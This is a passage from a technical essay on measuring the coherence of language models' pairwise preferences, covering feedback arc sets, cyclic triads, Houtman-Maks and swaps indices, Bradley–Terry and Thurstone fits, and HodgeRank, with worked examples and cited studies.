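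Even for a single fixed set of answers, the raw share tends to rise with the number of options. When the best ranking of all the options is applied to a random subset, it contradicts the same share of answers on average as in the full set, but the subset may have a better ranking of its own. The average share across subsets of a given size therefore cannot exceed the share for the full set. In the worst five-option pattern, where every option beats two others, the share is 30%, but the average across its ten triples is 17%. Testing one model on 20 options and another on 200 would therefore give the first an advantage.

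The most useful baseline is a simulation that keeps the same pairs and the same number of arrows, chooses every direction at random, finds the minimum number of reversals, and repeats. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* does this with 50 random graphs, and the model's answers were more consistent than the random ones with every wording. The random graphs have to match the design of the experiment. If the experimenter draws one arrow for each order of the options, random answers conflict on about half the pairs. By the order-swap formula, these conflicts add about 25 percentage points to the share of choices to reverse, before counting any cycles among the remaining pairs. Comparing such a graph with a baseline that has one arrow per pair would therefore make the model look less consistent than it is.

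### Finding the minimum exactly

Checking every ranking is practical only for small sets. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer checking a billion per second would take 77 years to get through the rankings of twenty options. niplav called the brute-force method in the first post "absolutely infeasible".

No known method is fast in every case. Finding the minimum feedback arc set of a tournament is NP-hard, a result that *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) credits to separate 2006 papers by Alon and Conitzer. An algorithm whose running time grew only as a fixed power of n could therefore be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. The Kemeny rule is hard even with exactly three voters, each giving one ranking. Madarasi proved that deciding whether some ranking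 achieves a given Kemeny score is NP-complete in this case, which had been an open question. Peters independently proved the same result using a reduction that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found.

An experimenter can easily merge several rankings from the same model, such as one per wording, if more than two thirds of them agree on each pair. The majority choices then form a ranking, and it is the unique best one. Suppose instead that the majorities formed the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Each of these choices would be missing from fewer than a third of the rankings, so at least one ranking would contain all three, which is impossible. Exactly two thirds is not enough, because the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (each listed from best to worst) produce this cycle with a 2–1 majority on each pair.

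For up to about 20 options, dynamic programming finds the exact answer quickly. It works out the best order for every small set of options and builds up to larger sets. Let f(S) be the fewest contradictions in any ranking of the set S. Some option x must come last in S, and every arrow from x to another member of S then contradicts the ranking. So

f(S) = the minimum, over each x in S, of f(S without x) + the number of options in S that x beats.

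In the five-option example, putting E last adds one reversal because E beats A. The other four options fit a ranking with no contradictions. For 20 options, the method goes through about a million sets, and each extra option doubles that number.

Integer programming can handle larger problems. *An exact method for the minimum feedback arc set problem* (Baharev, Schichl and Neumaier, 2015) describes two versions. The first has one yes-or-no variable per pair, recording which option ranks higher, and two constraints per triple that rule out cycles. The solver looks for the values that contradict the fewest answers. With 100 options, there are 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints.

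The second version has one variable per arrow, recording whether to remove it, and requires the solver to remove at least one arrow from every cycle. A graph can have far too many cycles to list, so Baharev and colleagues add them only as needed. In the five-option example, the solver might start with the cycle A over B, B over E, E over A, and remove the arrow from A to B. The cycle A over C, C over E, E over A remains, so the program adds it to the list. Only the arrow from E to A is in both cycles, and removing it leaves no cycles in the graph. This proves that one removal is the minimum, after the solver has used only two of the seven cycles. Baharev and colleagues designed this method for large graphs with few arrows per point, so it suits sparse designs better than full tournaments.

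### Heuristics and the errors they make

For large graphs researchers often settle for a heuristic, a fast method that finds a good ranking but perhaps not the best. In 1993 Eades, Lin and Smyth, in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*, introduced a popular one, which Blumer and colleagues use for language models. It fills a ranking from both ends:

1. If an option beats none of the remaining options, put it in the lowest free place. Repeat until there are no such options.
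2. If an option loses to none of the remaining options, put it in the highest free place. Repeat until there are no such options.
3. If options remain, take the one with the largest number of wins minus losses and put it in the highest free place. Return to step 1.

In the five-option example, every option has at least one win and one loss, so the first two steps do nothing. Wins minus losses are +2 for A and B, 0 for C, and −2 for D and E, so A and B tie for the highest score. If the program takes A, the other four options have no cycles, so step 1 places E, D, C and B from the bottom up. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, E, with one contradiction.

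If the program takes B instead, the remaining options A, C, D and E still contain a cycle, and A and C now tie at +1. Taking A next leads to the order B, A, C, D, E, which has two contradictions. Taking C next leaves A, D and E in a cycle, all tied at 0, and every possible order from there has three contradictions. The same answers can therefore score 1/10, 2/10 or 3/10 depending on how the program breaks ties. The highest correct score for any five-option tournament is 3/10.

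A heuristic can overstate incoherence but never understate it, because the true minimum cannot be higher than the number of reversals its ranking requires. The Eades heuristic has a weak guarantee. According to Baharev and colleagues, it reverses at most m/2 − n/6 of the m arrows between n options. For 100 options in a full tournament, this limit is 2,458 out of 4,950, or 49.7%, while taking the better of any ranking and its reverse already guarantees at most 50%.

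Geladaris and colleagues compared the Eades heuristic with their own slower method, which scores arrows with PageRank, the algorithm developed to rank web pages. On most of their random graphs, their method needed fewer than half as many arrows, so the heuristic can miss the minimum by a factor of two. On a network of word associations, the Eades heuristic needed 18.9% of the arrows and their method needed 14.9%. These graphs have far fewer arrows per point than a tournament, so the gap may differ for full sets of comparisons.

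The program can reduce this problem by running many times with random tie-breaking and keeping the ranking with the fewest contradictions. It can then try moving each option to every other place, keeping any move that lowers that number. In the five-option example, such moves turn all the bad rankings into A, B, C, D, E. The program can also look for cycles that have no arrows in common. Breaking each one takes a separate reversal, so the number of cycles found is a lower bound on the minimum. If a ranking has 12 contradictions and the graph contains 12 such cycles, 12 is the exact minimum.

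### When several rankings tie

Several rankings may achieve the minimum number of reversals. In a three-option cycle, three rankings do, and each option comes first in one of them and last in another.

Many rankings can tie for the minimum even when the share of choices to reverse is low. Suppose 30 options fall into ten groups of three. The model always picks an option from a better group over one from a worse group, but its choices within each group form a cycle. The minimum is one reversal per group, or ten of the 435 choices (2.3%). Each group has three equally good orders, so 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 rankings tie.

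niplav counted the nearest rankings for every possible directed graph on up to five options. The average rose from 1.5 with two options to 9.4 with five, and fewer than 10% of the five-option graphs had a single nearest ranking. Most of these graphs have missing or two-way arrows, which add to the ties. Tournaments tie less often. Of the 64 tournaments on four options, 48 have a single best ranking, compared with 16% of all four-option graphs in niplav's count.

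Tied rankings can still have much in common. In the example with 30 options, all 59,049 rankings put the ten groups in the same order. This is because, as niplav proved, if every option in one set beats every option outside it, every nearest ranking puts the whole set on top. An experimenter who publishes only one of the tied rankings would present the order within each group as a finding, even though the software picked it arbitrarily.

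It is safer to report only the comparisons on which every best ranking agrees. In Madarasi's terms, A "necessarily precedes" B if every best ranking places A above B. One can test this by finding the minimum again among only the rankings that place B above A. If the minimum rises, no best ranking has B above A. Such questions can be even harder than finding the minimum. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that deciding whether an option comes first in at least one best ranking is among the hardest problems in a class that researchers believe is larger than NP. For problems small enough for an exact solver, though, each test takes only one extra run.

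In the five-option example, the model chose E over A, but the only best ranking puts A above E. The model also picked A over B and B over E, and any ranking with E above A must contradict at least one of those two answers. The same is true of the paths through C and D, so requiring E to rank above A raises the minimum number of reversals from 1 to 3. Reversing the direct answer to preserve the three indirect paths is reasonable if that answer was a mistake, but less so if the model, like the candidate in Gustafsson's job example, judges distant options differently from close ones.

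## Counting cyclic triads and discarding options

The minimum reversal count does not measure how many options a conflict involves. In the five-option example, the model picks E, its worst option, over A, its best, and reversing that answer restores a ranking. If the model instead picked A over E but C over A, one reversal would still be enough, although the conflict would involve only the top three options.

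Counting cyclic triads, which are cycles of three options, distinguishes the two cases. Picking E over A creates three cyclic triads (A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E), one for each option ranked between A and E. Picking C over A creates only one (A, B, C).

### The coefficient of consistence

In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith turned this count into a score, the coefficient of consistence. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, restates it. If T is the number of cyclic triads and M is the largest number that n options can have, then

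coefficient = 1 − T / M, where

- M = (n³ − n) / 24 if n is odd
- M = (n³ − 4n) / 24 if n is even.

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect ranking. Five options can have at most (125 − 5) / 24 = 5 cyclic triads. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 when the model picks E over A, and 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 when it picks C over A.

The score needs no search through rankings. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and in a cyclic triad none does. An option that beats s others is therefore at the top of s(s − 1)/2 triples, and

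T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options.

In the example, A and B each win three comparisons, C wins two, and D and E win one each. This gives T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3. The formula also implies that T reaches its maximum when the wins are spread as evenly as possible.

The drawback of this shortcut is that the coefficient depends only on how many comparisons each option wins. Suppose the model follows the order A, B, C, D, E except for two answers, C over A and E over C. Each option has as many wins as in the original example, so there are again three cyclic triads. But the cycles A, B, C and C, D, E share no comparison, so removing every cycle takes two reversals.

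| Answers that break the order | Reversals | Cyclic triads | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over A | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C over A, E over C | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

Unlike the reversal count, the triad count gives more weight to conflicts between distant options, the ones Brocai and Becker regard as signs of real error. But it doesn't produce a ranking or show which answers to doubt.

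A model can even do better than chance on one score and worse on the other. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers for a triple are cyclic, so coin flips make 25% of triples cyclic on average. With five options that is 2.5 cyclic triads, so the example's three are worse than chance. But its single reversal is better than chance, because coin flips give an average of 1.32. Coin flips give an average coefficient of 0.5 with five options, 0.25 with ten and 0.09 with thirty, so a fairly high coefficient from a small set of options may mean very little. The formula for M also assumes no ties. Kułakowski shows that if the respondent may call options equal, four options can have four inconsistent triads, but the formula allows only two.

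### Discarding answers or options

Economists faced a similar problem with shopping data. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first, and a series of purchases can reveal a cycle. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, proposed looking for the largest subsets of the data without such cycles. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest consistent subset, often given as a share of all observations, though some economists report the share to discard instead.

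In a questionnaire made of pairs, each observation is one answer, or one arrow in the graph. The fewest answers we must discard to make the rest consistent is therefore the size of the minimum feedback arc set, so the index adds no information beyond that size. In the five-option example, we discard one answer and keep the other nine.

Houtman and Maks's own method, however, removes points from a graph rather than arrows. In their graph each point is a purchase, so removing a point discards one observation. In a preference graph each point is an option, and removing it discards every answer about that option. This gives a different score, which is the smallest number of options that must be dropped for the rest to fit a ranking. All three patterns in the table require dropping one option. That option can be A or E in the first pattern and A, B or C in the second, but it must be C in the third,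 where both odd answers involve C.

Dropping options never takes more steps than reversing answers, and can take far fewer, because dropping one end of each reversed arrow is always enough. Suppose a model ranks 99 options perfectly but answers at random about the hundredth, perhaps because its description is garbled. Even the best position for that option in the ranking will contradict about 42 of the 99 answers about it, and the graph will have about 1,200 cyclic triads. Dropping the option removes every conflict. The other two scores indicate only mild incoherence, with a reversal share below 1% and a coefficient of 0.97, and neither shows that every conflict involves the same option.

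Finding the largest consistent subset is hard in general. Houtman and Maks used branch and bound, a search that skips groups of candidates once it can show that none will beat the best found so far. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) gives a fast test of whether all of a person's survey answers fit one ideal point, but proves that finding the largest share of answers that fit is at least as hard as the original Houtman-Maks problem, which is NP-complete.

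### Choices from larger menus

The index is more distinctive when the model chooses from more than two options. *LLM Prompt Consistency*, part of the documentation for the software package PrefGraph, describes a small experiment of this kind. GPT-4o-mini chose from menus of two to four Python packages for making web requests, drawn from a set of five. It made 60 choices under each of five system-prompt settings, at a temperature of 0.7. Under each of three settings, all the readable choices fitted a single ranking. The program had to discard two of the 60 choices when there was no system prompt and three when the prompt asked for caution.

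The Houtman-Maks index doesn't measure how bad a discarded choice was. Suppose a model's ten pairwise answers fit the order A, B, C, D, E, and the experimenter then shows the model all five options at once. If it picks B, it has passed over one better option, and if it picks E, it has passed over four. The index discards one of the eleven observations either way.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, designed the swaps index to reflect this difference. For a given ranking, it counts the options in each menu that rank above the chosen one, then sums these counts, weighting each observation by its frequency. The index is the lowest such total across all rankings. Here, the index is 1/11 if the model picks B from the full menu and 4/11 if it picks E.

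They tried it on an earlier experiment in which 128 children and young adults each chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy participants were consistent. Among the rest, the swaps and Houtman-Maks indices had a rank correlation of 0.97, so the refinement seldom changes the order much. One exception is participants 119 and 60. Participant 119 becomes consistent after dropping two choices and participant 60 after dropping three, so 119 is more rational by the Houtman-Maks index. The swaps index reverses that order because 119's mistakes were worse, with five swaps against three for participant 60.

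Apesteguia and Ballester also asked when each index recovers the true preferences of someone who makes mistakes. The swaps index does so if, for every pair of options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus containing both. The Houtman-Maks index can fail under the same condition, for example if the person usually errs when offered only two particular options but chooses well from larger menus.

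These differences disappear when every menu is a pair. A chooser can then pass over at most one better option, so every mistake counts as one swap, and the swaps index, the discarded share and the reversal share are the same number. The Houtman-Maks index fails only one axiom in Apesteguia and Ballester's list that the swaps index satisfies. That axiom concerns splitting a menu into smaller ones, and a pair is too small to split. An experimenter who wants mistakes between options far apart in rank to count for more in pairwise data needs another measure. Two choices are cyclic triads and Apesteguia and Ballester's "positional" version of the swaps index, in which the weight of a swap depends on where the two options stand in the ranking.

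### Triage by language model

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the coefficient of consistence to test models' decisions about who gets scarce help. The models judged which of two homeless households in St. Louis was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. The households were single adults, families and young people, each group with its own questionnaire, and the patients came from a Boston hospital's records. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Llama 8B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, all small and open-weight.

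Each model, run at a temperature of 0.1, gave a decision and a short reason. The two sometimes contradicted each other, so a second model read the whole reply and extracted the final decision. The researchers first collected answers on all 435 pairs among 30 cases from each dataset. They then did two runs on the full datasets, each covering a random 40% of the pairs. For the 698 families, that is about 97,000 comparisons per run.

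Despite the missing pairs, about 3.6 million triples of families are complete, because all three pairs of a given triple are present with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Pairs are missing purely at random, so the share of complete triples that are cyclic is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

This table gives the coefficient for each model, averaged over the two runs, with the share of cyclic triples that it implies in brackets.

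| Dataset | Cases | Llama | DeepSeek-trained Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.93 (1.8%) | 0.84 (4.1%) | Between the other two |
| Patients | 500 | 0.90 (2.5%) | 0.84 (4.0%) | 0.82 (4.5%) |
| Young people | 561 | 0.92 (2.1%) | 0.85 (3.7%) | 0.84 (4.0%) |
| Families | 698 | 0.87 (3.4%) | 0.82 (4.6%) | 0.79 (5.2%) |

All the rates are far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. Llama was the most consistent in every dataset.

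Pokharel and colleagues argue that a practitioner should also check whether two runs produce the same ranking. A method that answers from a new random ranking on each run never produces a cycle, but its rankings are unrelated. It is also possible for a method to give the same cyclic answers every time. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Qwen had the highest agreement in all four datasets, despite having the lowest coefficient in three of them.

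That contrast is clear for families, where Qwen's tau was 0.93 and the other two models were at 0.88. For young people and for patients, Qwen led by only about 0.001, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs, so the ordering of the models on this measure is weak evidence. It is safer to conclude that more data can make a ranking more stable without making the answers behind it consistent, and simulations support this. With the coefficient fixed at 0.5, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 options to 0.79 with 100, because each option took part in more comparisons.

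### Why the coefficient stayed flat

Pokharel and colleagues find it surprising that the coefficient barely changed with the number of cases. Their benchmark is a Bradley–Terry model in which neighbouring options are equally spaced, so the log-odds of a correct answer are β for neighbours, 2β for options two places apart, and so on. Almost all cyclic triads then involve options close together in the ranking. The number of cyclic triads therefore grows in proportion to the number of options, n, while the largest possible number grows like n³, so the coefficient should approach 1 quickly. With β = 0.3, it is 0.86 for 30 options, 0.98 for 100 and above 0.999 for 698.

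In the experiment, the share of cyclic triples, r, stayed roughly constant instead. The coefficient is then 1 − r × k, where k depends only on the number of options. k is 2 for five options and about 3.6 for thirty, and it approaches 4 as the number grows. A constant r of 4% gives a coefficient of 0.855 with 30 options and 0.841 with 698, which looks flat on a graph. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' errors do not become rarer with distance in the way the noise model assumes.

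The experiment does not support that conclusion, because its design would produce a flat line whatever caused the errors. To vary the number of cases, the researchers drew random subsets of the original cases and kept the existing answers. Every triple is equally likely to appear in a subset of a given size, so the average share of cyclic triples must be the same at every size.

The noise model predicts a rise because each option it adds lies beyond the existing ones, which stretches the scale and creates many easy comparisons. Drawing more households from the same population fills in the existing scale instead. With β = 0.3, the best and worst of 30 options are 8.7 apart in log-odds. If 698 options share that range, the Bradley–Terry model gives a coefficient of about 0.82, close to the three models' scores on the 698 families. The results are therefore compatible with errors that become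 rarer as options get further apart, which is also what Brocai and Becker found when they measured distance directly. A proper test would compare the models' errors on close and distant pairs.

The average reversal share tends to be lower in random subsets than in the full set, but the share of cyclic triples is the same on average. An experimenter can therefore estimate the share of cyclic triples in a whole pool from 30 randomly chosen options. The estimate will not apply to a pool whose options are closer together or further apart.

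### Loops and near-misses in judging

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for loops of any length. They had models compare pairs of responses to the same instruction in both orders. They drew one arrow between two responses when the same one won both times, and counted the pair as tied, with arrows both ways, when the orders disagreed. They then found the strongly connected components, groups in which a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Their score is the share of responses in such groups, leaving out groups of fewer than three and groups in which every pair is tied. For Qwen2.5-Max, the score was 68%.

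This is much higher than a triad rate of a few percent, but a single answer can change it greatly. In the five-option example, choosing E over A puts all five options in one group, for a score of 100%, while choosing C over A puts three in a group, for 60%. A model that ranked 100 options perfectly except for choosing the worst over the best would also score 100%. Ties also raise the score. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three are in one group. Nearly all the intransitive triples in Brocai and Becker's data were of this kind, so order effects may account for much of the 68%.

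Yu and colleagues add a second score, structural entropy, meant to show how tangled the groups are. It combines how evenly wins are spread within each group with how the groups connect to other responses, then divides by the logarithm of the number of responses. A perfect ranking scores 0. The five-option example scores 0.93, and the version with C over A scores 0.65. Qwen2.5-Max averaged 0.81. When they removed the conflicting comparisons from a model's training data, leaving about 80% of it, the share of responses in loops fell from 64% to 51% and the entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the gain in consistency brought little gain in accuracy.

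Near-misses call for a measure based on probabilities. Suppose a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C. Counting triads gives the same result whether the judge then puts the chance that A beats C at 0% or at 49%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced soft non-transitivity deviation to tell such cases apart. It works in three steps:

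1. For each pair in a triple, use the Bradley–Terry model to predict the win probability from the other two pairs, by adding or subtracting their log-odds.
2. Measure the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are equal.
3. Average the three gaps.

For example, if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, the predicted probability that A beats C is 0.94.

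Xu and colleagues had two older OpenAI models judge answers from three language models at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo, 4.0% of instructions produced intransitive verdicts when the three models were far apart in quality, and 8.5% when they were close. The soft deviation was 0.112 in the first case and 0.143 in the second. Two sets of models tied at 4.0% on the simple count but had different soft deviations, 0.112 and 0.122. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% to 23% of instructions produced intransitive verdicts, however close the models were in quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared.

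The soft deviation can be positive without a cycle. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.8 each time, its choices fit the ranking A, B, C. The deviation is still above 0, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.94 for the last pair from the first two. The measure therefore mixes answers that fit no ranking with probabilities that fit no single scale of strength.

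## How well one utility scale fits the answers

Scores based on a utility scale take into account how often the model chose one option over the other, which majority arrows discard. The scale gives each option a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often the model will choose one option over the other. The answers are less coherent when the best-fitting scale predicts them less accurately.

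### Fitting a scale to choices

Most researchers fit a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score and choices follow the scores plus random noise. One is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference between their strengths. Thurstone's model, from 1927, lets each option's utility vary from one question to the next around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, so

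P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. If B's standard deviation is 3 instead, it is 62%. Fitting a standard deviation for each option allows for options that the model treats erratically. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every σ to 1, leaving one number per option, as in the Bradley–Terry model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes this simplified model and Bradley–Terry as the probit and logistic cases of the same kind of regression, and the choice between them seldom matters much.

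Suppose a language model answers ten questions about each pair of options from A, B and C. It picks A over B eight times, B over C eight times and A over C nine times. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the utility scores that make these answers most probable.

| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit | Thurstone fit (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| B over C | 80% | 78% | 77% |
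| A over C | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The fitted scores for A, B and C are 1.25, 0 and −1.25 in the Bradley–Terry model, and 1.03, 0 and −1.03 in Thurstone's. Neither fit is exact, because the AI model chose A over C less often than its A–B and B–C results imply.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to choices between films. Their program replaces each strength a with a positive number, π = e<sup>a</sup>, and repeats one update until the numbers settle:

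new π of A = wins of A / the sum, over A's opponents, of (comparisons with that opponent) / (π of A + π of the opponent).

In the small example, every option starts with a value of 1, and the first round changes A to 17 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.7, leaves B at 1 and changes C to 0.3. Later rounds bring the ratio of A to B to C to 3.47 : 1 : 0.29. If an option never loses, its π grows without limit, so a model whose answers always follow one ranking has no finite fit. Jee and Shaw add small fictitious counts to prevent this.

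### Accuracy as a coherence score

The experimenter can score the fit by predicting that the model will pick the option with the higher fitted number and counting how often the prediction is right. Any set of fitted numbers puts the options in an order, so accuracy on the pairs used for the fit cannot exceed 100% minus the reversal share.

The accuracy of a Bradley–Terry fit can fall short of that limit. In the five-option example, where E over A is the one odd answer, the fit gives A and B a strength of 1.01, C a strength of 0, and D and E a strength of −1.01. Options with equal numbers of wins get equal strengths when each pair has one answer, so the fit ties A with B and D with E. It gives E over A a probability of 12%, so it gets that answer wrong. If a tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 8 out of 10, while the ranking A, B, C, D, E matches 9 of the answers.

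Testing a utility scale on the same answers it was fitted to makes it look more accurate than it is. Even when answers about five options are coin flips, the best-fitting ranking matches 87% of them on average. Holding some pairs out of the fit and predicting those avoids this, because predictions of coin-flip answers are right 50% of the time on average.

Overfitting matters less when the experimenter asks about every pair in a large set. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave, ten times each. A Thurstone fit matched 9,554 of the majority choices, or 92.8%. Autenrieth held out no pairs for testing, but a fit to coin-flip answers would have matched only about 55%. Some of the 742 errors are weak evidence of incoherence, because 1,018 pairs split exactly five to five, and missing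 half of those would account for about 500 errors.

### The claimed rise with scale

Mazeika and colleagues were the first to use these fits to measure language models' coherence. They asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of their 500 events, fitted Thurstone's model to each one's choices, and tested the fit's predictions on choices left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with scale, while the probability that a random triple of options formed a cycle fell to below 1% for the largest models. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

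Two of their other tests examined more than how the options rank. They asked about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, which a ranking alone would not explain. They also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes worked better in larger models, which suggests that the utilities are more than a by-product of the fitting method.

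The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. A model that always answers "A" splits 50–50 on every pair once the experimenter pools both orders, and no fit can predict those pairs better than chance. Answers drawn from three 50–50 splits also form a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow, so accuracy would rise and cycles would become rarer even if the preferences behind the answers stayed the same. Small models may also misread some of the options. The study's proprietary models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, so the trend is not direct evidence about the much stronger models released since. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which varies options in graded steps, finds less coherence in current models than Mazeika and colleagues found in theirs, and attributes coherence more to reasoning than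 to scale.

### Cycles that high accuracy hides

A fit can predict nearly every choice and still miss cycles among similar options. In the earlier example of 30 options in ten groups of three, the model always picks the option from the better group but chooses in a cycle within each group. Only 30 of the 435 pairs are within a group, and a fit gets the other 405 right.

On the remaining 30 pairs, held-out prediction does worse than chance. Suppose a group's cycle is A over B, B over C, C over A, and the experimenter holds out the first pair. The other two answers put B above C and C above A, so the fit wrongly predicts B over A. The same happens whichever pair is held out. Holding out one pair at a time gives an accuracy of 405/435, or 93%, and only 10 of the 4,060 triples (0.25%) are cyclic, even though the answers within every group of three similar options form a cycle.

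GPT-5.1's results on the tutoring descriptions were close to these numbers, with 93% accuracy and 22 cyclic triples in a sample of 10,000. The results are consistent with the model choosing in this way, but they don't show that it does. Autenrieth also designed the options to be far apart, writing three descriptions for each of 48 teaching principles: one that followed the principle, one neutral and one that broke it. The top option in the fit was adapting lessons for pupils with poor eyesight and the bottom was presenting Western culture as superior, and a choice between those two tests very little.

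*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires 85% held-out accuracy before testing whether preferences affect behaviour, and all 28 combinations of model and subject passed. The example with 30 options would pass too. The threshold is a reasonable check that options with high and low fitted utilities really differ, but a weak test of coherence among options of similar value.

Asking mainly about close pairs lowers held-out accuracy. Jee and Shaw asked each of eight models to make 20,000 pairwise choices among 200 films, concentrating after a first pass on films with similar strengths and on the top quarter of the ranking. Held-out accuracy was only 69% to 83%, but cycles made up only 3.8% to 12.7% of the triples with all three pairs observed, compared with 25% for coin flips.

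For each model, Jee and Shaw also simulated a chooser that had the model's fitted strengths and made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated chooser produced cycles in 16% to 20% of triples, more than the real model in every case. The models' answers were therefore more transitive than the fit implied, even though the fit's accuracy was modest. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs, because 75% on close pairs may reflect more coherent preferences than 93% on a mixture of close and distant ones. Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs would make such studies easier to compare.

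### Least-squares misfit

Accuracy uses only the direction of each prediction. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method that also uses the size. The method, known as HodgeRank, starts with a number Y<sub>AB</sub> for each pair, the strength of the preference for A over B, which is negative if B is preferred. The number could be a difference in ratings or prices, or the share of answers for A minus the share for B. HodgeRank then finds the scores s that minimise

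the sum over pairs of w<sub>AB</sub> (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> − Y<sub>AB</sub>)²,

where the weight w<sub>AB</sub> is usually the number of comparisons. Dividing this minimum by the weighted sum of the squared strengths gives the share that no scale can explain. Jiang and colleagues treat the part left over as a certificate of reliability for the ranking: if it is large, the data have no good overall ranking.

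A single utility scale explains none of the preferences in a pure cycle. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with strength 1. If every pair is compared equally often, an option's best-fitting score is the sum of its strengths against the others divided by the total number of options. For A this is (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and B and C also score 0. The best fit therefore predicts a strength of 0 for every pair and misses each by 1, so the unexplained share is 3/3 = 100%.

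No other scores fit better. Around the loop, the differences between scores add up to 0, while the strengths add up to 3. The three misses therefore add up to 3, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the misses are equal.

The calculation is also much easier than finding the fewest reversals, since it only requires solving linear equations. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes it as an efficient way to repair inconsistent preferences. For preferences over gambles, however, niplav found that a graph with weighted arrows could not even represent some inconsistencies that are common in people.

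*Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes HodgeRank as splitting the data into a consistent part, a locally inconsistent part and a globally inconsistent part. The local part comes from triples whose strengths don't add up. The global part comes from longer loops and appears only when some pairs are missing. In the earlier cycle of four options with two pairs missing, all of the misfit is global.

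Jiang and colleagues suggest that when most of the misfit is local, the order of options far apart on the scale is reliable, but the order of those close together may not be. They imagine gourmets who disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

The method requires measured preference strengths. If the experimenter instead gives every choice a strength of 1, even a perfect ranking does not fit exactly. For A over B, B over C and A over C, the best-fitting scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The fitted gap between A and C is then 4/3 instead of 1, the other two gaps are 2/3, and 11% remains unexplained. The unexplained share is 20% for a perfect ranking of five options and approaches a third as the number of options grows. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021), which calls its version of the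 measure the "cycle ratio", likewise warns that it can be positive because of the sizes of the strengths.

When all strengths are 1, the misfit also gives no information beyond the triad count, because in a full tournament it depends only on the number of options and the number of cyclic triads. The five-option example and every other five-option tournament with three cyclic triads leave 68% unexplained.

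### Right direction, wrong size

Suppose a model values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $5 more than C. The first two amounts imply that A is worth $20 more than C, four times the stated difference. The choices still fit the ranking A, B, C, so the reversal share is 0, there are no cyclic triads, and a fitted scale can predict every choice.

The best scores for A, B and C are $5, $0 and −$5, which miss each stated amount by $5. An agent that traded at the stated amounts would lose money even though its preferences contain no cycle. Starting with C, it would pay up to $10 for B and up to $10 more for A, then accept $5 to go back to C, losing as much as $15 per round.

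Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models for this kind of inconsistency. They were concerned with software that asks a model what a user would pay for things, fits a utility function to the replies, and acts on it. The judgements are therefore about a described person's preferences, not the model's own. In one test involving flights, the person mainly wanted a low fare and would generally accept a less convenient flight to save money.

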